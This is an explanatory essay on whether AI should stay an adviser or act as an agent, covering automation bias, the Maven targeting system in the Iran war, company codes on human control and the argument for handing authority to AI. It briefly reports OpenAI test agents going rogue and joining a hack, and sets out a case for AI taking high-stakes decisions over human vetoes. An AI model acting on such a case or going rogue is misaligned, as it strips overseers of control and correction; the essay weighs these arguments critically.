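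Many people still use AI mainly as an adviser or collaborator. In January 2026, Anthropic found that collaboration made up just over half of conversations in its chat app, while automation dominated among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Claims Journal (2025) reported that 77% of that business use was automated, often by delegating a whole task. Businesses that connect an AI to their software probably want to automate something, so the figure is weaker evidence about businesses in general.

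### The cost of waiting for a person

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern predicted that people would prefer agents. Gwern's economic argument is that a machine that acts saves people the time of carrying out its advice. Drivers, for example, would rather get to their destination without driving than receive excellent directions.

The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one step of a process. If a human step takes up a share h of the total time, then however fast the other steps become:

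Greatest possible speed-up = 1 / h

If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a human, speeding up its calculations can at most double its overall speed. Similarly, if a ministry takes ten days to analyse a malaria plan and the minister takes two more to read and sign it, faster analysis can't bring the total below two days.

| Who does the analysis | Analysis | Minister's decision | Total | Total without the minister |
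|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 days | 2 days | 12 days | 10 days |
| Calculator | 1 hour | 2 days | 49 hours | 1 hour |

Leaving out the minister saves two days in either case. A ministry that plans one campaign a year can easily wait that long for a human decision. But when the calculator does the analysis, including the minister makes the process 49 times slower, which matters more to an organisation that makes thousands of decisions or has a rival. Gwern's argument is therefore much stronger for traders and armies than for health ministries.

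Trading also shows what can happen without the human step. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern did not find this very surprising, since no profitable firm in that business could keep many humans in the process, and the few it had would struggle to find a fault in time. But trading programs usually work within limits on what they may buy and how much they may lose. A ministry could likewise let its calculator reorder nets whenever a warehouse ran low, up to a fixed sum, and keep larger decisions for the minister. A series of such permissions, each sensible, might end the machine's confinement to advice without anyone deciding to let it govern.

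AI companies are a good test of the economic argument because they have the best agents and strong rivals. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the code Claude writes has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate accompanied Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also proposes measuring how well people oversee the agents.

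The 26% figure is rough because Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models. Outsiders have had trouble checking such figures. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Even if the true share were half of Anthropic's estimate, it would have grown at least thirteenfold in six months, assuming February's figure was accurate.

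These figures support Gwern's claim that there is pressure to remove the human step. But Anthropic's engineers still review code even though reviewing slows them down, so the figures don't show that companies give in to that pressure completely. "Led under human supervision" describes an arrangement between advice and independence, in which the machine chooses the steps and people can stop it.

The same pressure can change an adviser's objective even while it still only gives advice. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It then switched to REINFORCE, a method that learns from the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the project's lead author, who called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that the system could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still choose every video, but in the terms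 used for a utilitarian calculator, YouTube had replaced a reporting machine with a maximising one, because the maximising one did better by the company's own measure.

Gwern suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, has also come to behave as though it were pursuing traffic and advertising revenue. This would happen if Google kept testing different versions on drivers and retaining whichever got the most use. A company that sold utilitarian calculators to health ministries could unintentionally produce the same kind of behavior by keeping the versions that ministers renewed.

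### Does a system that acts also think better?

Gwern also argues that systems that can choose actions become more intelligent than those that can't. These actions include choosing which part of an input to examine, how long to work on a hard question and which examples to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another photograph of a dog, and would learn faster if it could choose to see more cats. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves. It then played against itself, exploring positions that had not appeared in human games, and rose from professional to superhuman strength.

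An agent can always choose to only speak, so the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool. This proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares only performance, so it leaves out the damage an agent might do while learning, or if it had the wrong goal.

The record since 2016 supports this argument less clearly than the economic one. Language models acquired much of their broad ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how the tool AIs Gwern describes learn. That counts against the idea that a system without agency must fall far behind. But Gwern observes that GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents remarkably well. Companies have since trained models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks. Models that can search, run code and take time to reason also do better on hard problems than models that answer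 at once.

Most of these actions don't require any authority over the outside world. A calculator could choose which malaria studies to read and how long to work on each forecast, then show the minister a ranking. It would be an agent in managing its own reasoning, but still an oracle because it could only give advice. Gwern's argument about intelligence therefore supports letting a calculator organise its own work more strongly than letting it run the malaria campaign.

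Some things can only be learned by intervening. If nobody knows whether families in the north will hang up their nets, the quickest way to find out is to deliver some and count how many are hung. A calculator that could order trials would learn faster than one that had to wait for each one to be approved. But the ministry could approve a hundred small trials at once, which would recover most of the lost time and leave the decision about the whole country to the minister.

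### How a human decision becomes a formality

Officials could keep the power to approve a calculator's recommendations but stop judging them for themselves. Suppose a calculator recommends how to share out medicines among clinics, and sends 400 recommendations a day to one official who works eight hours. The official has 72 seconds for each, which is enough time to check that the form is complete but not whether another clinic needs the medicine more.

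More time would help only if the official used it to question the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

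Accepting a recommendation can also be reasonable. A hypothetical diligent official spots 80% of the calculator's wrong recommendations but also refuses 5% of its right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 recommendations as the calculator improves.

| Calculator's accuracy | Wrong ones refused | Right ones refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 36% |
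| 98% | 16 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 75% |
| 99.8% | 1.6 of 2 | 49.9 of 998 | 97% |

The official's skill is the same in every row, but with the best calculator nearly every refusal is a mistake, and a manager who looked at the record would tell the official to stop interfering. Whether the manager would be right depends on the stakes. At 98% accuracy, the official does more good than harm if following a wrong recommendation is, on average, more than about three times as bad as refusing a right one. At 99.8%, it has to be about 31 times as bad. Review is still worthwhile where a rare error would be catastrophic, but the official would be wrong on most working days and catch a serious error only occasionally.

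Fear of blame also makes it harder for officials to overrule the calculator. If they follow it and turn out to be wrong, they can point to its record, an excuse they lose by overruling it. The public may not accept that excuse, since Myers and Everett's participants would blame someone more for following an AI's moral advice than for following a human's. But officials deal with their managers every day and with the public mostly after a scandal, so their managers' views probably influence them more.

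People who seldom decide also get worse at deciding. Gwern compares them to drivers who follow satellite navigation, and describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. The humans' remaining contribution was mostly preparing opening moves before the game.

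In chess, people can tell from the results when the human has become a burden. A ministry would have no such signal for the moral part of a recommendation, so it could not tell whether its official's refusals were blunders or the last check on a machine with the wrong values. It could plant a few bad recommendations among the real ones and count how many the official caught. This would show whether the official was paying attention, but it would work only for errors the ministry already knew how to recognise.

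### Maven in the Iran war

The US military already uses a machine adviser for decisions about killing. Palantir's Maven Smart System analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, and operators review the results. The Pentagon gave it long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026, and according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven does not try to maximise wellbeing, but it is a useful case because people kept the formal decision while the machine prepared the options.

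The US and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (Georgia Tech, 2026) cites the Washington Post for much the same number. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, or about one every three minutes.

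These averages don't show how long anyone spent on a target. Planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, and several teams could work at once. If 100 officers had divided the targets among them and worked around the clock, they could have spent more than two hours on each one. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small", and that mistakes would follow. He added that a design flaw in such a system can have outsized effects, because the machine does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations.

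One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials confirmed American involvement. The reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

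Outdated intelligence could have misled officers even without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. Over-reliance is the more specific charge that officers accepted a recommendation they would otherwise have questioned. Investigators could test it if they knew how long officers had looked at the Minab file, who had raised the warnings, and how many other recommendations the same officers had refused that day. Until the Pentagon publishes these kinds of details, the case shows how fast an advisory system can run, but not that automation bias caused the children's deaths.

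O'Connor also quotes Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, who thinks it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. A check after a strike comes too late for its victims, but it can protect others if people act on what they find. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* complains that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account to the public after grave civilian harm.

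In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the military's early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased there after AI was introduced, though that alone doesn't show that AI was the cause.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need to know when to question the task they gave it. Feldstein points out that targeting systems generate as many promising targets as possible, and that nobody was using them to ask whether more strikes would win the war. In July, the American commander said that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, but the war continued. Similarly, a ministry whose calculator was very good at ranking districts for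 bed nets could keep distributing nets long after it should have asked about drains or vaccines.

### What keeps a human in charge

Humans still make the decisions in some jobs, even after decades of better machines. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, although the autopilot does most of the flying and Gwern doubts that human pilots make flights safer overall. Judges still pass sentence and ministers still sign orders. Gwern accepts that law, and the fear of rare disasters or of many machines failing together, can slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

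Judges also show that automation bias is not inevitable. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a calculated risk score when they set bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed their practice at first but gradually returned to their old habits. They had professional confidence, legal authority and no competitor who would gain by following the score. A health minister has much the same advantages, but a junior official with 400 recommendations to approve has none of them. Such independence can be bad for the people affected, since the judges' old habits may have been worse than the score.

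The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation might try to satisfy this rule by having somebody click "approve", but a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made that harder. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to give someone a loan. By that reasoning, a calculator that only displayed a number could still count as making decisions.

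Companies have begun to write their own rules. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

This is evidence that a large company sees some value in giving up performance for control. The rules are only a draft, though. Microsoft had not yet used them in training and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. They are also meant for machines that act, since a model that only answered questions would seldom have a task to abandon. Microsoft wants to keep a human veto over agents, which is a weaker restriction than confining them to advice.

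Others want developers to build only tools. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three. Developers could still build powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties. A utilitarian calculator that answered any question brilliantly but could do nothing else would qualify, because it would have little autonomy.

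K. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that the market might produce a similar limit on its own, because narrow tools would outcompete general agents. Mostly the opposite has happened. The leading products of 2026 are general-purpose models that people use as agents, although those agents do call on many narrow tools.

A tool-only law would be hard to enforce, because a tool becomes an agent as soon as someone has it carry out its answers instead of displaying them. Programmers connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line soon after its release in 2020. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but that wouldn't show them whether users had connected a model to something that lets it act. If a tool-only law held for ten years and then failed, the first people to break it could turn the excellent planning software developed in that time into agents.

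### Moral choices inside ordinary tasks

Moral decisions might stay with people longer than coding has. A programmer can run tests on an agent's code within minutes, but nobody can test the weights behind a moral recommendation. A machine can therefore build a convincing record as a programmer much faster than as a moral judge. Major moral decisions are also rare, so waiting for a person to make them wastes little time. And people want someone to hold responsible, which matters less when the worst outcome is a broken website.

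These reasons matter less if people judge the machine by its visible results. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the medical computer over the doctor once they read that it succeeded more often. A calculator that had cut malaria deaths for five years would have a similar record, and people might trust its values because its forecasts had been good. Some would also think that handing decisions to the machine was right in itself, not just convenient.

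People may also delegate moral decisions without noticing. Suppose the minister decides, after careful thought, to send nets to the north, then gives an agent $9,000 to deliver as many as possible. Delivery costs $1 per net in villages near the road and $3 in the hills.

| Plan | Nets near the road | Nets in the hills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many nets as possible | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Equal numbers | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,500 |

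The agent chooses the first plan if the roadside villages can use all 9,000 nets. In following its instructions, it has also decided that families in the hills get nothing because they are expensive to reach. A utilitarian might defend that choice and Tasioulas might not, but nobody in the ministry considered it, because they saw only a transport question.

Ordinary work involves many such choices. An agent that books clinic appointments decides who waits, and one that writes software for a transplant list has to decide what happens when two patients have equal scores. If businesses and governments delegate these tasks because agents are cheap and fast, they delegate the moral choices too. A ministry could therefore limit its utilitarian calculator to advice on major questions while agents with no stated moral theory decided thousands of smaller ones.

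The ministry could tell its agents to stop and ask whenever a plan would leave one group worse off so that another could gain. An agent would have to recognise these cases, which is hard when almost any use of a budget has losers. It would also have to ask often, and wait each time for an official who already had 400 recommendations to approve.

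## Could keeping the machine to advice be a mistake?

If a machine came to judge moral questions much better than any person, a rule that people always decide would let the worse judge overrule the better one. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that human control could mean losing nearly all the value the future might hold. The essay is probably the strongest case yet for handover, which means giving AI the authority to make high-stakes decisions instead of only advising on them.

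### The argument for handover

The first premise is that AIs could exceed people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Bentham's Bulldog reasons that developers can aim directly for compassion and honesty, whereas human evolution was not directed at goodness. More intelligent decision-makers would be better at problems such as dividing the resources of space without a wasteful race. They could also respond to threats that develop faster than any human can think.

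The second premise is that most of the future's value depends on moral questions that philosophers have not settled. One is whether it is good to create lives that are only slightly happy. The total view counts every happy life as a gain, while a critical-level view counts a life as a gain only if its wellbeing exceeds a certain level. Suppose that level is 5 units, and the same resources could support either of two populations.

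| Population | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 lives at 1 unit each | 100,000 | −400,000 |
| 100 lives at 10 units each | 1,000 | 500 |

Choosing the smaller population loses 99% of the possible value if the total view is right, but choosing the larger one is a disaster if the critical-level view is right. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future. He expects human control to lead to a future that nobody steers by any moral theory, which would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise.

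The third premise, that people who heard the right answers would probably ignore them, bears most directly on Oracle AI. Many people who conclude that they should stop eating meat, or give away most of their money, carry on as before. Bentham's Bulldog expects the same response if a superintelligent adviser told people that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously. People readily correct the errors they don't mind correcting, so those that remain will tend to be the ones they most want to keep. An oracle could therefore answer the most important questions honestly and correctly but have little effect on what people do.

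The essay does not recommend handing over to today's models. It sets six conditions:

- alignment: strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals;
- philosophical aptitude: a real interest in moral truth and a willingness to reach conclusions that people don't hold;
- no lock-in: values that can still change in response to new arguments;
- coherence: stable preferences that change only for good reasons;
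- intelligence: enough ability for the decisions in question, and an immense lead over humans before AIs make most of them;
- testing: a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AI.

A utilitarian calculator would fail at least two of the conditions that Bentham's Bulldog sets, philosophical aptitude and openness to change, because it applies one theory whatever arguments it meets. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to look for objective moral truths and follow them, if there are any. If there are none, Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to act like a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would end up accepting the total view, for example, that view would get half the seats. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still want to limit a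 utilitarian calculator to giving advice.

But the difference might not last. A reflective AI that became convinced of total utilitarianism would make the same choices as a calculator programmed with it, and people would already have agreed to let the AI act.

### How well do the premises hold up?

Bentham's Bulldog supports the premise about virtue by observing that AI models are already nicer and more reasonable in conversation than most people. Progress has been quick. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* recalls that even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach for language models until developers began training them to follow instructions. But a polite answer about honesty is weak evidence of what a machine will do when cheating would help it succeed. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)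 mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue in July and took part in a hack. The alignment condition in Bentham's Bulldog's essay allows for this problem, since it requires good behaviour in important situations where the AI could misbehave.

The premise about intelligence is easier to accept, at least for matters of fact. Speed is a weaker reason than it looks, because the decisions with the highest stakes are often not urgent. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that most of the value at stake lies in distant regions of space, and notes that reaching them will take a very long time. People could spend a century debating how to use another galaxy and lose only a small part of its value. They would have less time if rival powers were racing to claim it, as Bentham's Bulldog fears. People could let machines respond to cyberattacks or epidemics within narrow limits without letting them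 decide the long-term future.

The argument about lost value depends heavily on what happens if handover goes wrong. We can give the best possible future a value of 100 and human control a value of 1, the most that the essay's guesses allow, and assume that handover either leads to the best future or fails.

| Value of a failed handover | Chance of success above which handover has the higher expected value |
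|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −10 | 10% |
| −100 | 50.5% |

If a failed handover would merely leave the universe empty, handover is worth trying with a one-in-fifty chance of success. If failure could produce suffering on the scale of the best future's happiness, handover needs a better than even chance. Nobody knows which row is right. Acting on the first row is also alarming, because people would be accepting a 98% risk of losing everything for a future they might not recognise as good.

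People can also wait before handing over control. If fifty more years of testing would raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, the delay would be a small loss compared with what it protected. Bentham's Bulldog mostly agrees, since the essay is about whether to hand over control and leaves the timing open. But Bentham's Bulldog worries that measures to prevent a handover now would make one less likely ever to happen.

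Some evidence supports the claim that people would ignore moral answers. Lyu and colleagues' utilitarian chatbot made people more utilitarian about dilemmas but did not significantly change which policies they supported. On the other hand, many societies have abolished slavery and extended the vote, even though powerful people lost a great deal from both changes. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that human decisions have improved dramatically, and doubts only that they will improve enough in time.

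This premise also makes a voluntary handover harder to imagine. Voters who reject an adviser's recommendation to spend money on wild animals would presumably also refuse to give that adviser control of the budget. The essay argues in response that people already leave the future to later generations whose values may differ from theirs. It also suggests a deal in which each side lets AIs decide because it expects them to prove it right. Such a deal could bring consent, but most parties would have consented because of a mistaken prediction and would discover the mistake too late to object.

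### Checking a judge who knows more than you

Moral questions, unlike chess games, have no agreed result to test a machine against. People who ask a machine how much an insect matters don't already know the answer, so they can't use it to check the machine. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that AIs able to answer the important moral questions correctly are possible. The sequel argues that people already know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. If evolution produced minds capable of such knowledge by accident, developers who aimed at it might do better.

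In one proposal, called an "escalating ladder", philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The idea is plausible for one step, because most people can recognise better philosophy than they can write.

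Errors can build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of picking better successors, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 60%, and of twenty about 36%. Graders may also reward arguments that are good at persuading graders. In a Forethought podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-assessment would work well enough. The speakers also discussed the opposite danger, that people would reject every strange-sounding conclusion and so lock in something mediocre.

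The other main proposal comes from Carl Shulman, co-author of the paper on super-beneficiaries. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, varying, for example, how far they trust intuitions or how much they prefer simple theories. They would test the AIs on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the moral questions to whichever did best. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but admits that moral questions may need the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning.

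That admission matters when the health ministry chooses where to send bed nets. Two AIs could forecast malaria equally well and still recommend different districts because they weigh severe cases against mild ones differently. Shulman's test would eliminate careless reasoners but keep both of these AIs. If AIs with very different methods all arrived at the same weight, that would be better evidence, though less so if they had all learned from the same human books.

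Bentham's Bulldog has a fallback scenario in which AIs never solve ethics but become somewhat better philosophers than the best humans. According to the sequel, they would make more sensible decisions than people would but still lose most of the future's possible value. This scenario is easier to believe, but it lacks most of the gain that was supposed to justify the risk.

### Does better judgment give a right to rule?

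Even if the tests worked and a machine's moral judgment really was better, it would not follow that the machine should be in charge. The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy." Someone can be right without having authority over others. A doctor who knows far more than a patient about cancer still needs the patient's consent to operate.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already accept arrangements in which most of them don't decide, such as electing representatives and not letting children vote. Nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop. The value of democracy may lie only in the good decisions it tends to produce. But elections are a poor comparison because voters can remove a representative who disappoints them. Children are a better one, but most of them eventually get the vote, while people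 under a superintelligent AI might never catch up with it.

The essay's stronger reply is that human decisions affect others who have no say. A parent who refuses treatment for a dying child has a much weaker claim to be left alone than a patient who refuses their own. Bentham's Bulldog expects almost all future sentient beings to be digital, and cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If humans kept all power, they would exclude nearly everyone. On this view, handover extends the liberal tradition instead of ending it. One form of handover would give digital minds political rights and let them outvote humans.

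This reply depends on digital minds being conscious and on their votes being their own. Software can copy itself, so in a country with ten million human voters, a company could run eleven million copies of one obedient program and win every election. The essay recommends that governments tightly restrict who may create such AIs. It also suggests that governments hand over power only when leading AIs from competing companies agree on a plan, so that no company could impose its own values. Both safeguards would have to be in place before the first election in which digital minds vote.

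Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans would keep unrestricted control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care about what happens near Earth and have no plans for other galaxies, so they would give up little that they wanted. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that serious moral errors could continue in the human region, but considers this worth accepting.

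The compromise resembles the one that Shulman and Bostrom suggested. *Suicidal Compassion*, which takes the opposite side on handover, doubts that anyone could guarantee such a split. The essay's own conditions are also hard to reconcile, because it calls for AIs that can revise any of their values after reflection but must keep a promise to humans for millions of years. In the year 3000, an AI might conclude that the solar system would hold far more wellbeing if the AI managed it. Making the promise impossible to revise would lock in a value. Otherwise, people would be relying on every later round of reflection to reach the same answer.

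### Taking control back

The promise would matter less if people could reverse a handover. Bentham's Bulldog recommends a legal process for this, like a constitutional convention, if handover happens early. He adds that harm could become permanent under human control too, because humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. But people who keep control can still hand it over later if they don't destroy themselves. Once AIs run the courts, the power grid and the army, a vote to take back control succeeds only if the AIs obey it, so the legal process would give people no more security than the AIs' good character already provided.

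People would also need to be able to govern again. Officials who had not allocated a health budget for forty years might win the vote and then not know which districts needed bed nets.

The case for handing over control is also weaker if people can take it back. Bentham's Bulldog opposes a human veto by comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, but a right to take back control is a veto over the whole arrangement. If people would reject advice to spend heavily on wild animals, they would probably also remove an AI government that did so without asking. The Forethought podcast therefore raised the alternative that humanity should "tie ourselves to the mast" and make the handover permanent. Someone who believes the third premise has reason to prefer this, but it would also make any mistake about the machine permanent.

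The comparison with Carlsen works because everyone knows that he is trying to win. If there were a real chance that someone had paid him to lose, it would be worth letting a beginner veto an obvious blunder. So the argument against a human veto over the AI can be no stronger than the evidence that the AI has the right aims.

### Could confinement wrong the machine?

If digital minds might deserve votes, an AI adviser's interests might matter too. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that if AIs have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. An oracle that wanted only to answer questions could be such a servant, even if it was content. The objection would be different for a maximising machine that people prevented from acting, because it would want to do more than give advice.

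Bales's argument covers only AIs that have moral status, and nobody knows whether any do. A small chance of wronging a machine could still justify simple precautions, such as not building advisers with desires of their own when a predictor and a few lines of ordinary code would do. But it is a poor reason for giving the machine control. A genie that enjoys obeying commands is as much a willing servant as an oracle, and respecting a being's autonomy does not normally include putting it in charge of other people's health budget.

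### Advisers that leave the judging to people

Some philosophers want machines to improve human judgment without replacing it. The artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2017 would start from the user's values. A minister might tell it that a severe case of malaria counts three times as much as a mild one and that no district should get less than half of what another gets. The advisor would gather the facts, apply those principles more consistently than the minister could, and recommend a plan. Its main difference from a utilitarian calculator is that it would have no moral theory of its own.

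The machine would also base its advice on bad values if its users held them. A minister who cared only about districts that had voted for the government would get excellent advice on how to favour them. The designers could rule out such principles, but then some of the values behind the advice would be their own.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers objected that users of such an advisor would be too passive once they had entered their values. The assistant they proposed instead would mostly ask questions. It might point out that the minister claims to value every child equally but plans to send nothing to the hills, and ask what justifies the difference. It could also supply facts and expose faulty logic, but the minister would have to reach the conclusion.

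The Socratic assistant is too slow for a minister to use on all of 400 decisions, but it suits the few that set the weights for the rest. It isn't neutral either, because a skilled questioner can lead someone a long way by choosing which inconsistencies to mention. A machine that asked about the hills every day and never about animals would steer the minister without recommending anything.

Neither design deals with Bentham's Bulldog's worry about people who know what is right and don't do it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) address that problem more directly in *Rage against the authority machines*, arguing that inspiring people to act morally improves their motivation, whereas merely telling them what to do does not, and that designers should build moral advisors that inspire. They also consider the risk that people who rely on advice will lose their moral skills. An inspiring machine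 could change what people do without taking the decision from them, though it would need the same persuasive power that makes a dishonest adviser dangerous.

Huw Price and Karina Vold, philosophers at Cambridge, doubt that people can get the safety of a good machine without giving up some freedom. Their "getting started" problem is how to tell machines what to aim for when humans are confused about it themselves. Their "destination" problem is that ethically superior machines might limit people's options so skilfully that nobody noticed, and they ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo".

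Price and Vold accept that people are better off without some freedoms, such as the freedom to keep slaves or to smoke in restaurants. But citizens argued for those bans and can argue against them, which the residents of a zoo can't do. Their example of a machine that already raises both problems is one that allocates a health system's resources. It might be fairer and more efficient than people, but somebody would have to specify its goals, and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. Specifying the right goals matters just as much for a machine that only gives advice, because advice based on bad goals is bad advice. But such a machine reduces people's discretion only to the extent that they stop questioning it.

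### Is it reasonable to defer to a moral expert?

People often defer to experts about facts, but they are more reluctant to do so about right and wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2021 that machines in particular don't deserve moral deference. In Sparrow's view, people should act on moral advice only from someone with moral authority, who has shown wisdom and compassion and can stand behind the words. Listeners judge these qualities partly from a person's face, body and voice, which a machine lacks.

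The ethicist Nikolaj Møller answers this argument in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). Readers often recognise wisdom in an author they have never seen. A shy man with no public authority may still have excellent judgment, and people who know this have good reason to follow his advice. Møller concludes that better judgment is what matters, and suggests relevant moral experience and freedom from distorting influences, such as racial bias, as credentials for it. Someone who suspects that a friend at work is being harassed, for example, might sensibly ask an outsider who has seen such cases before.

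This seems right for the outsider, but the example is easy. The person asking already believes that harassment is wrong and only needs help recognising it. A machine could earn trust on questions like that by agreeing with careful people in clear cases. But people who disagree about whether insects count morally, or whether a larger population is better, disagree about the standard itself, and neither of Møller's credentials settles that. An AI free of human bias may still have picked up its own bias in training. *Against Moral Deference* (2026) adds that a car that uses utilitarian calculation to choose the least harmful crash remains "morally passive", although it applies an ethical rule.

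Acting on a conclusion one doesn't understand also has drawbacks. Møller imagines Ann and Greg, a couple who care about the environment and ask a moral advisor app whether to have a child. It tells them not to. Even if the app is a better judge than they are, Møller finds it hard to imagine that they would simply obey. If they did, they could not explain the choice to each other in ten years, or tell when changes in their circumstances had made the advice outdated.

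A minister is less free to defer to the machine than Ann and Greg are, because other people bear the consequences. "The machine is usually right" might be a sensible private reason for sending the nets north, but it gives parents in the south nothing to examine or dispute. Deference is most reasonable when the machine has a record on similar questions, the user shares its aim, and mistakes can be corrected. Many of a health ministry's forecasts meet these conditions, but few of the questions that Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand over to the machine do.

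### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of the largest AI companies discussed this question publicly in autumn 2026. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson, Ball said that people in the industry shared this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. In the version published in November, *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) examined how people could keep control of their institutions and described the views as personal.

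In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reported from San Francisco that many people in AI see rule by a benevolent machine as one of the better outcomes available. One person at a large AI company told Teslo that it was not a preferred outcome, but that there was no other option once superintelligence existed and it was better than everyone dying. Teslo asked how anyone could establish that such a machine was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented.

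Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once the figures show they are safer.

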